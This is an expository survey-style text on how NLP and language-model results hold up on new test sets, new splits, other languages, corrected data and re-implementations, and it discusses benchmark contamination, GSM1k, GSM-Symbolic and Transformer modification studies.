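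Miller and colleagues see no evidence of wear in these results, but the best models did lose more than the older ones. XLNet, the top model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while a much weaker system fell from 77.2 to 76.5. Mild wear would produce roughly this pattern, a small loss that grows with the score. The team had also answered about a thousand questions from each set, and their own score fell from 95.1 to 92.4. Since they had not tuned their answers to the old test set, the more likely cause is that the new reference answers are slightly less consistent, which lowers high scores the most. Measuring human scores on both sets is worthwhile because it helps separate these two explanations.

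The other three sets used the same collection procedure but different texts. Model scores dropped by an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while the human score fell by at most 3 points. These sets test the broader claim that the models can read other kinds of text. The fresh Wikipedia set serves as their baseline, as a rerun under the same conditions would, and suggests that the collection procedure itself accounts for a drop of only about 1.5 points.

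### Splitting the same data differently

Redividing existing data takes only computing time, so it is a practical alternative when collecting new data is too expensive. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) redivided the data used to train and test English part-of-speech taggers. Researchers had long trained taggers on one fixed set of *Wall Street Journal* sections from the Penn Treebank corpus and tested them on another. Gorman and Bedrick chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018, each reported to have the best score of its time on this standard split, and got six of them to run.

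On the standard split, two of the six taggers matched their published accuracy exactly, the others came close, and each was significantly better than its predecessor. The researchers then retrained all six on 20 random splits of the same data, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They repeated this on OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with new annotation. For each pair of taggers, the table shows on how many of the 20 splits the newer one was significantly better.

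| Older → newer tagger | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| TnT → Collins | 20 | 20 |
| Collins → LAPOS | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS → Stanford | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford → NLP4J | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J → Flair | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking holds on other splits. The exception is the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, which was 0.13 points on the standard split. Gorman and Bedrick describe the Stanford tagger as overfit to that split and not a genuine improvement. That goes too far for the Penn Treebank, where it scored below LAPOS on only two of the 20 splits. Their significance threshold also gets stricter with every extra split, a practice Bestgen objects to. On OntoNotes, the Stanford tagger was behind on 14 splits, so it probably has a tiny lead that depends on who annotated the text.

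Accuracy was slightly higher on random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick attribute this to random splits putting sentences from the same article in both the training and test data. In the standard split, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and only once in the test data, an imbalance that a random split would rarely produce.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, object that random splits can put text from the same articles in both the training and test data, whereas people want a tagger for new text that nobody has annotated yet. On seven language tasks, they compared random splits with new samples from similar sources, such as later tweets or headlines from the following year. To make scores on different samples comparable, they calculated the share of a simple baseline's errors that the system removes.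 For a tagger, this share was 0.962 on random splits and 0.927 on stories from the Xinhua news agency. For detecting swapped words in sentences from books, it was 0.808 on random splits and 0.450 on the new sample. The share was higher on random splits for all seven tasks.

Tests on fresh data could also reverse the ranking of two models. Removing one layer from the tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the Xinhua stories from 0.927 to 0.930.

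The new stories come from Xinhua rather than the *Wall Street Journal*, but a simple classifier could tell them from the Treebank's development section with only 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for telling apart the Treebank's own development and test sections. By that measure, the new stories are not much more different from the development section than the old test set is. Søgaard and colleagues concede that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result.

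Random splits are good for checking whether a ranking depends on one lucky division of the data, but they are poor for predicting the score on future text. A split by date or a new sample is better for that. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later ranked six taggers by cross-validation over two datasets, using a statistical model that can also classify taggers as "practically equivalent", a description that would fit the Stanford tagger and LAPOS well.

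Each new split requires retraining the model. Gorman and Bedrick needed a computing grid to train the Flair tagger 20 times, and doing the same with a large language model is impractical. Much of its training text also comes from the web, where the test items may appear. Researchers therefore have to write new items for these models, and when scores drop on the new items, contamination is the main suspected cause.

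### Two replacements for GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 primary-school arithmetic word problems, 1,319 of them for testing, which OpenAI released in 2021. It became a standard measure of mathematical reasoning, and by mid-2024 the top models scored over 95%. To find out how much of this performance came from memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a new set, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

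Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Each writer first saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. Other annotators then solved the problems without seeing the answers. After the team dropped problems with disputed answers and ran a quality audit, 1,375 remained. The team then cut the set to 1,205 so that the answers were about as large as in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with bigger numbers.

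The team also checked whether GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. Given five problems, one of them from GSM1k, 19 annotators identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two models with training data from before GSM8K scored about the same on both sets, but this check is weak because models that old solve so few of the problems.

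The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. With test sets of this size, a gap of up to about 3 points at 80% accuracy could be chance, so the large drops are real but many of the small ones may not be.

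Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test problems word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have a larger drop (squared rank correlation 0.36), which suggests that contamination was part of the cause. The models could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved over half of them.

A model may have seen the test even if its score drops only slightly on fresh items. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score did not drop, and its developers seem unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues reasonably think that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it remembers them. Fresh items therefore show whether contamination inflated a score, but not whether the training data contained the test.

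Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private so that it would not leak in turn, and promised to release it by June 2025. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) criticized this because other researchers could not use the dataset. Its alternative, 100 templates with 50 versions each, is public and can generate new problems indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues argued that such templates only vary the numbers in a few existing problems, and so cover a tiny part of what a new writer might come up with.

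Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. For 21 of them, the score on the 100 original problems was more than one standard deviation from the average score on the new versions, usually above it. They suggested contamination as one explanation. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers, and their critics focused on the changes to the numbers.

The paper shows one template in full. The original problem has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template draws the number of toys from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it could never produce the original problem. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* estimates that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by about 4.5 points through addition errors alone. The model's overall drop was 5.9 points. One template cannot represent all hundred,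 but Długosz and colleagues later confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole set.

The other criticism was statistical. In the blog post's test, which used only 100 original problems, 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one, Llama3-8b, did better. That test ignores the link between each original and its 50 versions. Długosz and colleagues, whose analysis accounts for that link, found a drop for 8 of 20 models. They then reworded the worked examples in the prompt in four ways, two of which asked for the answer as a short program. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer statistically significant with any of the four. They found just two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, for which repeating learned patterns was the only explanation left.

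The most quoted result in the GSM-Symbolic paper came from a different change. Adding an irrelevant remark to each problem lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with the same version of GPT-4o and with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems were never public, so Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks, and the first results showed almost the same drop. GPT-5.5 then checked 945 of the remarks and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. One rejected remark was that some of a player's three-point baskets were later ruled to be two-pointers, which a sensible reader would take into account. On the problems with the 117 irrelevant remarks, no model's drop was distinguishable from zero.

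As with ImageNet, the new items unintentionally differed from the old ones. The filter may have overcorrected, since a model that screens the remarks could keep mainly those that models easily ignore. But when a second screening model kept 36% instead of 12%, the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

### Testing for contamination

The most direct way to check whether test questions appear in the training data is to search it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that finds exact strings in web-scale text. In DCLM-baseline, an open training corpus, the search flagged 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test. This works only when developers publish their corpus, which most leading ones do not. An exact search also misses paraphrases and translations, and a match shows only that a model could have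 learned the item.

Developers can search their training data for benchmark items and rescore the model without the flagged ones. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small models, does this with exact matching and a search for similar meaning. On most benchmarks the original and cleaned versions differ by at most 2.5 points, and some scores rise slightly after cleaning. This is useful evidence, but the cleaned set is a different sample of questions. If the items that circulate most on the web are also the easiest, removing them also lowers the score of a model that never trained on them.

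Outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, as in the GSM1k study, which linked the drop in models' accuracy to the likelihood they assigned to the original questions. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, points to another test, which uses the order of the items. A benchmark file lists its questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that assigns that order a higher probability than shuffled versions has probably trained on the file.

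Another way to check for contamination is to hide part of a test item, such as a wrong answer option, and have the model fill it in. Wrong options are hard to deduce, so a correct guess suggests that the model has memorised the item. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this method to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed correctly far more often on three existing benchmarks, including the machine learning questions of MMLU-Pro, than on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance. They still guessed correctly on some of the new questions, which no model can have memorised, presumably because the options follow a pattern. The rate of correct guesses on new questions is therefore the right baseline, and a rate above zero does not by itself prove contamination.

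When a program generates the test, renaming is an easy way to get fresh items. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced every concept and proper name in the script that generates ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles (for example, "animal" became "angel"). Falcon3 10B did significantly worse on the new puzzles, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 89.7% to 99.3% with the plain prompt and changed by at most 1.3 points with three more elaborate prompts. Contamination cannot explain a gain of almost 10 points, so something else can change these scores a lot. A drop of similar size in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence of contamination.

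New test items don't stay fresh, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark that keeps adding newly published text, cautions that recency alone does not make a test set clean. An exam question from last month may be a light rewrite of one from ten years ago.

The problem also seems to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. Some could reproduce complete test questions and their reference answers, neither of which was in the prompt. Giving no credit for these items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking. Scores on the old CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets were too high but still put models in the right order. Researchers can no longer count on that when contamination varies this much between models.

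## Moving a method to other languages, domains and corrected data

The new test sets for ImageNet, SQuAD and GSM8K were meant to resemble the old ones, so any difference between them was unwanted. A researcher can also choose data that differ in a known way, such as another language, another kind of text, speech instead of writing, or the original items with a flaw removed.

The best way to choose such data is to consider what the method needs in order to work. Horsmann and Zesch doubted that the LSTM tagger could cope with large tagsets, so they chose their corpora to test this. Without a specific doubt like this, a lower score is hard to interpret. The essay grader did badly on English exam essays, for example, but perhaps any grader would have. It helps to include some new data on which the method should work, and to run a rival method on all the new data, because scores on different datasets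 are rarely comparable.

### Matching words across languages without a dictionary

A program learns word vectors for each language separately, so the vectors for English "dog" and Italian "cane" end up in unrelated places. In 2018 Artetxe and colleagues published a method that lines up two languages without a dictionary or any translated text. It relies on the isometry assumption, which is that words relate to one another in much the same way in every language, so that one language's vectors are roughly a rotated copy of the other's. In outline:

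1. For each of the 4,000 most frequent words in a language, list its similarity to the other words of that language and sort the list. Pair the words whose sorted lists look most alike across the two languages. The list for English "two" resembles the one for Italian "due" more than the one for "cane".
2. Find the rotations of the two sets of vectors that bring the paired words closest together.
3. Pair each word with its nearest neighbour after the rotation. This gives a better dictionary, so return to step 2, and stop when the fit no longer improves.

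The dictionary from step 1 is nearly all wrong (0.52% correct for English and Italian), but it beats a random one. Step 2 has an exact solution. Let the rows of $X$ and $Z$ hold the two languages' vectors, and let $D_{ij}=1$ if the dictionary pairs word $i$ with word $j$. The rotations $W_X$ and $W_Z$ should maximise

$$\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\,(X_i W_X)\cdot(Z_j W_Z),$$

and the singular value decomposition $X^\top D Z = USV^\top$ gives them as $W_X=U$ and $W_Z=V$. In step 3 the program at first ignores a random 90% of the possible pairs, which keeps it from settling too early. It also marks down "hub" words that are close to everything, using a correction called CSLS.

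Artetxe and colleagues paired English with German, Spanish, Italian and Finnish. Every run succeeded (translated more than 5% of the test words correctly), and average accuracy ranged from 33% for Finnish to 48% for German and Italian. Garneau, Godbout and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Self-Learning Method for Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Mappings of Word Embeddings*, repeated all four pairs and came within 0.3 points of each published average. They then added Estonian, Persian, Latvian and Vietnamese, because earlier work had found that unsupervised methods tend to fail on distant languages.

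Every run succeeded for Estonian and Persian, with average accuracies of 26.7% and 34.5%. About one in ten Latvian runs succeeded, and no Vietnamese run did. The Latvian average of 2.6% isn't representative of either the best run (23.4%) or the failed runs, so the success rate is more useful here.

Garneau and colleagues conclude that the method becomes brittle when a language has less in common with English. Their results on four languages support this only loosely. The method mostly failed on Latvian, which is Indo-European like English and Persian, but always succeeded on Estonian, which is not Indo-European.

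In *A Closer Look on Unsupervised Cross-lingual Word Embeddings Mapping*, Pluciński, Lango and Zimniewicz (2020) rewrote the program and closely matched the original accuracies. They also added Polish, Czech and a pair without English, Spanish–Polish, and replaced the original vectors from the program word2vec with vectors from fastText, which also learns from pieces of words. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. In each case either all ten runs succeeded or none did.

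| Language pair | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 48.1% | 57.1% |
| English–Spanish | 37.5% | 56.8% |
| English–German | 48.3% | 0.1% |
| English–Finnish | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| English–Polish | 29.9% | 36.1% |
| Spanish–Polish | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| English–Czech | not tested | 0.1% |

German is a close relative of English, and the method fails on it completely with fastText vectors. Spanish–Polish fails with one kind of vector and works with the other. Belz and colleagues summarise both studies as finding worse results on more distant language pairs, but distance alone can't explain this table. The outcome depends on the pair and the vectors together. (The jump for Spanish is harder to trust, because Pluciński and colleagues left out test words that had no fastText vector, and these may well have been the difficult ones.)

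They also tested the isometry assumption directly. They used a simple search for the pairing of words that made the two languages' similarity tables as alike as possible, and replaced the pairing from step 1 with the result. For English–Spanish with 1,000 words, the new pairing fitted the assumption better than the original one, but every run that started from it failed, while seven out of ten runs succeeded with the original step. So the method probably works for some reason other than the one its designers gave, which makes it hard to predict where it will fail.

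The results support only a fairly narrow claim, that the method works between English and Italian, Spanish or Polish with either kind of vector. For other pairs, users have to try it, and those without a dictionary also have no test words to help them notice a failure. *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning* (2020), a wider comparison of such methods, also casts doubt on whether good mappings are always possible with little supervision.

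The harder languages also changed which parts of the method appeared to matter. Without the random 90% in step 3, the method does no worse on German, Spanish and Italian, but it never succeeds on Finnish, Estonian, Persian or Latvian. Testing only the three easy languages would have made this part seem unnecessary.

The instructions published with the code left out CSLS, and Garneau and colleagues at first got scores 5 to 7 points too low. For Estonian, the success rate falls from 100% to 10% of runs without CSLS.

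### An English model on Korean, Arabic and Spanish

Belz and colleagues count ULMFiT, a method for classifying texts, among the results that held up under varied conditions. Howard and Ruder introduced it in 2018. They train an LSTM to predict the next word in English Wikipedia text, continue the training on texts from the new task, and then add layers that assign the categories. On six English datasets, its error rates were 18 to 24% lower than those of the best earlier methods.

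Abdellatif and Elgammal (2020), in *Text Classification Using Language Modeling*, reran all six experiments with less computing power. Three error rates were slightly lower than the published ones and three slightly higher, and all six still beat the older methods. Abdellatif and Elgammal then applied the same model, pretrained on English and splitting text by English rules, to Korean product reviews, Spanish questions and Arabic news.

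| | Korean reviews (error) | Spanish questions (error) | Arabic news (F1, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best older method | 32.43% | 18.55% | 73.0 |
| ULMFiT | 50.62% | 28.27% | 62.0 |
| ULMFiT without pretraining | 50.85% | 31.54% | 51.0 |

Belz and colleagues are too generous in reporting that the outcomes were confirmed for all three datasets as values, findings and conclusions. The original finding was that ULMFiT beats older methods, but here it loses to the best of them by 10 to 18 points. The finding that pretraining on English helps did hold, but only the Arabic gain is convincing. The Korean gain is 0.23 points, and the Spanish gain is about 15 of 450 questions, which could be chance. Running a second model that reads the text backwards lowered the error on all three English datasets where Abdellatif and Elgammal checked this, but it helped on none of the new ones.

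Abdellatif and Elgammal tested how well one model trained with Howard and Ruder's method carries over to languages it has never seen. This was a harsh test of the method, because someone who wanted a Korean classifier would repeat the training steps with Korean Wikipedia. Both kinds of test are sensible, but a trained model's failure in a new language is weak evidence that the method would fail there, so a report has to state whether it moved the method or the model.

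### The Alsatian tagger

Alsatian is a group of Germanic dialects with no standard spelling and very little digital text. In 2018, Magistry and colleagues published a part-of-speech tagger that adapts word vectors to such languages, with an accuracy of 0.91 for Alsatian. Millour, Fort and Magistry (2020), in *Répliquer et étendre pour l'alsacien*, wanted to test how well the tagger handles variation between dialects. Although Magistry had been on the original team, they first had to get the tagger running again. The original code was gone because the researcher who ran the experiments had finished a postdoc and lost access to the machines.

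A partial rewrite scored 0.78. Using more raw text and a consistent set of tags raised this to 0.81, and an undocumented option raised it to 0.87. A second rewrite, cleaned up by someone outside the original team, averaged 0.89. The review by Belz and colleagues treats 0.87 as a result on a different dataset, and its appendix gives the shortfall as more than 10 BLEU points, although BLEU doesn't apply to taggers. Both 0.87 and 0.89 come from attempts to repeat the original, so the gap to 0.91 arose in those attempts, not from a change of dataset.

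Millour and colleagues made the deliberate change by dividing the annotated text into northern and southern dialects. Nouns and adjectives tend to end in "-e" in the north and "-a" in the south.

| | Tested on northern text | Tested on southern text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on northern text | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Trained on southern text | 0.74 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the tagger is sensitive to dialect because the southern tagger's score drops from 0.79 to 0.74 on northern text. But the northern tagger does hardly better on that text, so the drop mostly shows that the northern test text is harder. It is fairer to compare the two taggers on the same test text. Training on the right dialect then adds 5 points in the south and 1 in the north, but the test sets have only about 500 and 760 words, so chance alone can shift a score by a few points. All four scores are also at least 0.10 below the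 0.89 for the full corpus. Each tagger in the table trained on roughly 4,000 or 6,000 words instead of 10,000, which probably lowered its score more than the dialect did.

### A language-model finding in four more languages

Few recent studies test a finding about language models in new languages while holding everything else fixed. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, does this for a finding about repetition. Wang repeats a word up to 30 times in a prompt and then measures how likely the model is to produce it again. As the number of copies grows, the word becomes more likely directly after the repetitions, but if the prediction comes one sentence later, the probability rises at first and then tends to fall. In English, all 13 models showed this drop by Wang's main measure.

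To check whether the drop occurred only in English, Wang ran the same test on four multilingual models in Spanish, Chinese, German and French, with three translated sentence frames per language. Two of the models couldn't be tested in Chinese because their tokenizer kept no suitable Chinese noun as a single token. The drop appeared in all 42 remaining combinations of model, language and frame.

This looks like a perfect result, but the main measure could hardly have come out otherwise. For each word, the drop is

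$$\frac{P_{\text{peak}} - P_{30}}{P_{\text{peak}}},$$

where $P_{30}$ is the probability after 30 copies and $P_{\text{peak}}$ is the highest probability at any number of copies, including 30. It can never be negative. A word whose probability climbs unevenly and happens to peak at 20 copies counts as a drop, and the average over dozens of such words will be above zero even if there is no real decline.

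In a stricter check that Wang also reports, the average curve over all words turned down before 30 copies for 12 of the 13 English models but only 30 of the 42 new combinations. So the effect occurs outside English, though less regularly than the first count suggests. A fairer test would find each peak using some of the sentence frames and measure the drop on the others. Before a study moves a finding to new data, it is worth checking that the measure could show a failure.

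### Six datasets instead of one

Target-dependent sentiment analysis identifies the sentiment a text expresses about a specific thing it mentions. For example, "The screen is lovely but the battery is hopeless" is positive about the screen and negative about the battery. Moore and Rayson (2018), in *Bringing replication and reproduction together with generalisability in NLP*, list 13 earlier papers on this task. Six reported results on only one dataset and none on more than three, so nobody could tell which method was best.

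Moore and Rayson reproduced three families of methods. The first, by Vo and Zhang, summarises the word vectors to the left and right of the target and passes the summary to a standard classifier. The second, by Wang and colleagues, also uses the words that a grammatical parser links to the target. The third, by Tang and colleagues, uses LSTMs. The plain version runs one LSTM over the sentence and does not take the target into account. TDLSTM uses two LSTMs, one for the text on each side of the target, and TCLSTM also attaches the target's vector to each word's vector.

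The reruns revealed details the papers omitted. Scaling all features to the same range, which Vo and Zhang didn't mention, could change the results by about a third. Moore and Rayson trained each LSTM with 30 seeds, and the averages were 3 to 4 points below the published scores, though the best runs came closer.

They then ran everything on six English datasets. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the sentiment classes, for four of the seven variants. The first two also use lists of positive and negative words.

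| Dataset | Pooled vectors | With parser | TDLSTM | TCLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tweets (Dong) | 65.7 | 68.1 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| Election tweets | 45.9 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| General social media (Mitchell) | 42.9 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Laptop reviews | 63.7 | 64.5 | 57.9 | 46.8 |
| Restaurant reviews | 57.7 | 61.0 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
| Spoken phone reviews (YouTube) | 55.6 | 68.0 | 45.5 | 38.1 |
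| **Mean** | 55.3 | 59.4 | 53.7 | 48.4 |

All three original papers used Dong's tweets, on which the seven variants are within 4.5 points of each other. On the spoken reviews they are almost 34 points apart, so the tweets were a poor test for comparing them.

Tang and colleagues reported that TCLSTM was slightly better than TDLSTM on Dong's tweets (69.5 against 69.0). Moore and Rayson compared the two on six datasets and found the same order on Dong's tweets, but TDLSTM scored higher on the other five, by up to 11 points. On average, TCLSTM barely beat the plain LSTM, which ignores the target. They ran each LSTM with only one seed in this comparison, so the small gaps mean little, but three of the five are over 7 points. Even on Dong's tweets, the average over 30 seeds favours TDLSTM (65.6 against 65.2).

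The parser-based method has the best average, but half of its lead over pooled vectors comes from the spoken reviews, the only dataset where Moore and Rayson consider it clearly ahead. They suggest that a parser helps there because the sentences are more complex, perhaps as a result of being spoken. This is plausible, but the dataset is also the smallest (798 examples) and the only one about phones. A second set of spoken reviews on another subject would test the explanation, and transcripts paired with written reviews of the same phones would test it better.

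### Removing a flaw from the data

Correcting a dataset also changes the data, but a method's failure on the corrected version bears directly on the original claim. A corrected test that removes an unintended shortcut is closer to what the original experiment was meant to measure. By contrast, nobody claimed that ULMFiT's English model would work on Korean, so failure there would not contradict the original result.

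In *SemEval-2018 Task 12*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) set the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task as a competition. A system reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two statements connects them. For example, the claim might be that a town centre will have less traffic, and the reason that the bus is now free. The options could be "drivers will switch to a free bus" and "drivers will not switch to a free bus". The two options are similar in wording but imply opposite claims. The dataset has 1,970 items.

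BERT, then a leading pretrained language model, reached 77% on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, three points below the average untrained person. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao showed that statistical cues in the wording accounted for the entire result. Suppose, for example, that a test has 100 items with two options each. In 60 items exactly one option contains "not", and that option is right in 40 of them. A program that picks the option with "not", and guesses on the remaining items, will score about 60% without reading the argument's claim or reason.

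The way the task is built allows a neat correction. If the claim is negated, the other option becomes the right one. So one can add a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer switched. In the example, the option with "not" is now right in 60 of 120 cases, and the program falls to 50%. Only a system that takes the claim into account can do better. On Niven and Kao's corrected data, every model they tried scored no better than chance. (Today's models are far stronger, and this tells us nothing about them.)

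Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, recreated six systems from the competition. According to Belz and colleagues, one score was identical to the original, the other five were within 0.04, and the ranking did not change. Scores were much lower on a corrected version of the data.

By this field's measures, the first part of that study is a nearly perfect reproduction, with almost the same values and $P = 1$ across all 15 pairs of systems. But the conclusion that the systems had some grasp of arguments still does not hold. A rerun uses the same flawed data, so the flaw produces the same scores each time. The essay grader's scoring bug had the same effect on a smaller scale. A closer reproduction on the same test set makes us more certain that the scores are stable, but not that the test measures comprehension.

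Corrections can add problems of their own, as the new numbers in GSM-Symbolic did. Negated claims may read awkwardly, and a system trained on the flawed items has learned to use their cues. It is therefore fairer to correct the training data as well, retrain the systems, and have people answer the corrected items. If people still do well and the retrained systems don't, awkward wording is unlikely to explain the systems' errors.

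Researchers can also check uncorrected data for such cues by hiding part of the input. In this task, a system given only the two options, without the claim or reason, should score about 50%. If it scores well above that, the options themselves contain cues to the answer. This check takes one extra training run.

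## Changing the system: implementation, components and model

Rodrigues and colleagues kept old systems and corrected the data under them. A study can also keep the data and change the system, which covers three quite different things:

| What changes | What stays | What the study tests |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Method, data, evaluation | Whether the published description is enough to get the result |
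| The surroundings of a component: architecture, size, training budget | The component | Whether the component helps outside the setting where its inventors developed it |
| The whole model | Data, prompts, scoring | Whether a finding is about one model or about models more widely |

Many studies make several of these changes at once, which makes a lost gain hard to explain.

### New code for the same method

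If new code written from the paper gives the same result, a quirk of the original program is unlikely to have produced it. Pluciński and colleagues' rewrite of the word-matching method gave the same result. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the fault could be in the new code, the original code, or a detail that the paper left out. Caines and Buttery's rewrite of the essay grader did not match the original at first, and the fault was in the new code.

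The problem gets worse when the new code also goes into a new setting. Let $g_o$ be the published gain from a component, $g_r$ the gain from the new code in the original setting, and $g_n$ its gain in the new setting. Then

$$g_n - g_o = (g_n - g_r) + (g_r - g_o).$$

We can split the change in a component's gain in the same way as the change in score in the section on reruns. The new setting accounts for $g_n - g_r$ and the new code for $g_r - g_o$, where $g_o$ is the original gain, $g_r$ is the gain with the new code in the original setting, and $g_n$ is the gain with the new code in the new setting. Few studies measure $g_r$, because it means rebuilding the original experiment for every component. An easier check is to load the same trained weights into both programs and see whether they give the same outputs. This catches mistakes in the network but not in the training procedure.

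### Fifty-one Transformers in one codebase

The Transformer is the network design behind almost all current language models. Researchers have proposed many improvements to it since 2017, but most users have ignored them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues re-implemented many of these improvements in one codebase at Google for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021).

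Their baseline had 223 million parameters. Each variant used the same data and (with a few exceptions) the same training settings, and roughly matched the baseline in either parameters or arithmetic operations. They pretrained every variant on web text, then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests), news summarisation and question answering. Separately, they trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. These are a few of the results:

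| Variant | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | SuperGLUE | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU, a gated activation function | 1.789 | 76.0 | 27.0 |
| RMS normalisation, a simpler way to rescale a layer's inputs | 1.821 | 75.5 | 27.1 |
| Switch Transformer, which sends each token to one of many sub-networks | 1.758 | 75.4 | 26.8 |
| Half as many layers, each wider | 1.857 | 73.6 | 26.7 |
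| Transparent attention, extra connections between encoder layers | 1.874 | 54.3 | 26.8 |
| Universal Transformer, one layer applied repeatedly | 2.053 | 70.1 | 23.9 |

Narang and colleagues concluded that most modifications do not meaningfully improve performance. Their results support this more strongly for pretraining loss than for SuperGLUE. Of the 51 variants, 15 reached a lower pretraining loss than the baseline, while 28 scored higher on SuperGLUE. Only six beat the baseline on all five measures: three gated activation functions, RMS normalisation, the Switch Transformer and a closely related design. The last two have several times more parameters than the baseline but use only some of them for each token.

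The SuperGLUE scores probably make the variants look better than they are. All four changes to the network's depth, whether deeper or shallower, raised the score by 2 to 5 points, although three of them gave a slightly worse pretraining loss. The most likely explanation is that the baseline's SuperGLUE run was poor. The repeated runs covered only the early part of pretraining, so nobody knows how much the fine-tuned scores vary by chance. A better baseline score would reduce the 28 and strengthen the paper's conclusion.

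The variants that helped were mostly small changes, designs with more parameters or computation, or methods invented in the codebase used for the comparison. The last group's success may mean that gains depend on implementation details, as the paper suggests. But Fedus, Tay and Shazeer had proposed several of these methods and also co-wrote the comparison, so their methods probably got the most expert treatment.

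Narang and colleagues considered and rejected the other explanations for the failures. To rule out bad re-implementations, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all six approved it. Their approval is useful, but it doesn't show that the code reproduces the original gains, and the paper doesn't report $g_r$ for any technique. The failures could therefore come from gains that were never real, from the new code or from the new setting.

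*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* tested the effect of tuning on one method, the Universal Transformer. Its loss early in pretraining was 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. Of 25 other configurations, two improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline. One case can't show that tuning would also fail to bring other methods up to the baseline. Still, the paper's argument that a really useful change should work without special tuning is reasonable for someone deciding what to adopt. It is less fair as a judgment of the original papers, which may have claimed only that a tuned version helps.

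Later practice has tended to support the study's findings. RMS normalisation and gated activation functions (SwiGLU or a close variant) are now standard in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

### The same question at a larger scale

Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a new set of 19 modifications on models with one to three billion parameters. The paper gives the number as 20 because it includes the baseline. The baseline now contained SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, and the main measure was average accuracy on 12 language benchmarks instead of pretraining loss. Three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

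| Modification | Gain at 1.2 billion parameters (points) | Gain at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick (attention that ignores weak matches) | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm (mixed placement of normalisation) | +0.7 | training failed |
| QK-Norm (normalisation inside attention) | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with another gated activation | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| HyperConnections (extra channels between layers) | −2.0 | training failed |
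| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | −18.0 |

At the smaller size, six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. Only Softpick and HybridNorm remained after Zhao and colleagues corrected for making 19 comparisons. At the larger size, HybridNorm's training broke down with all three seeds, so only Softpick passed both tests.

Even the Softpick result is less certain than this suggests, because the correction treats the standard deviation from three runs as exact. A test that accounts for the small number of runs gives a p-value of 0.005 with three seeds on each side, or about 0.10 after multiplying by 19.

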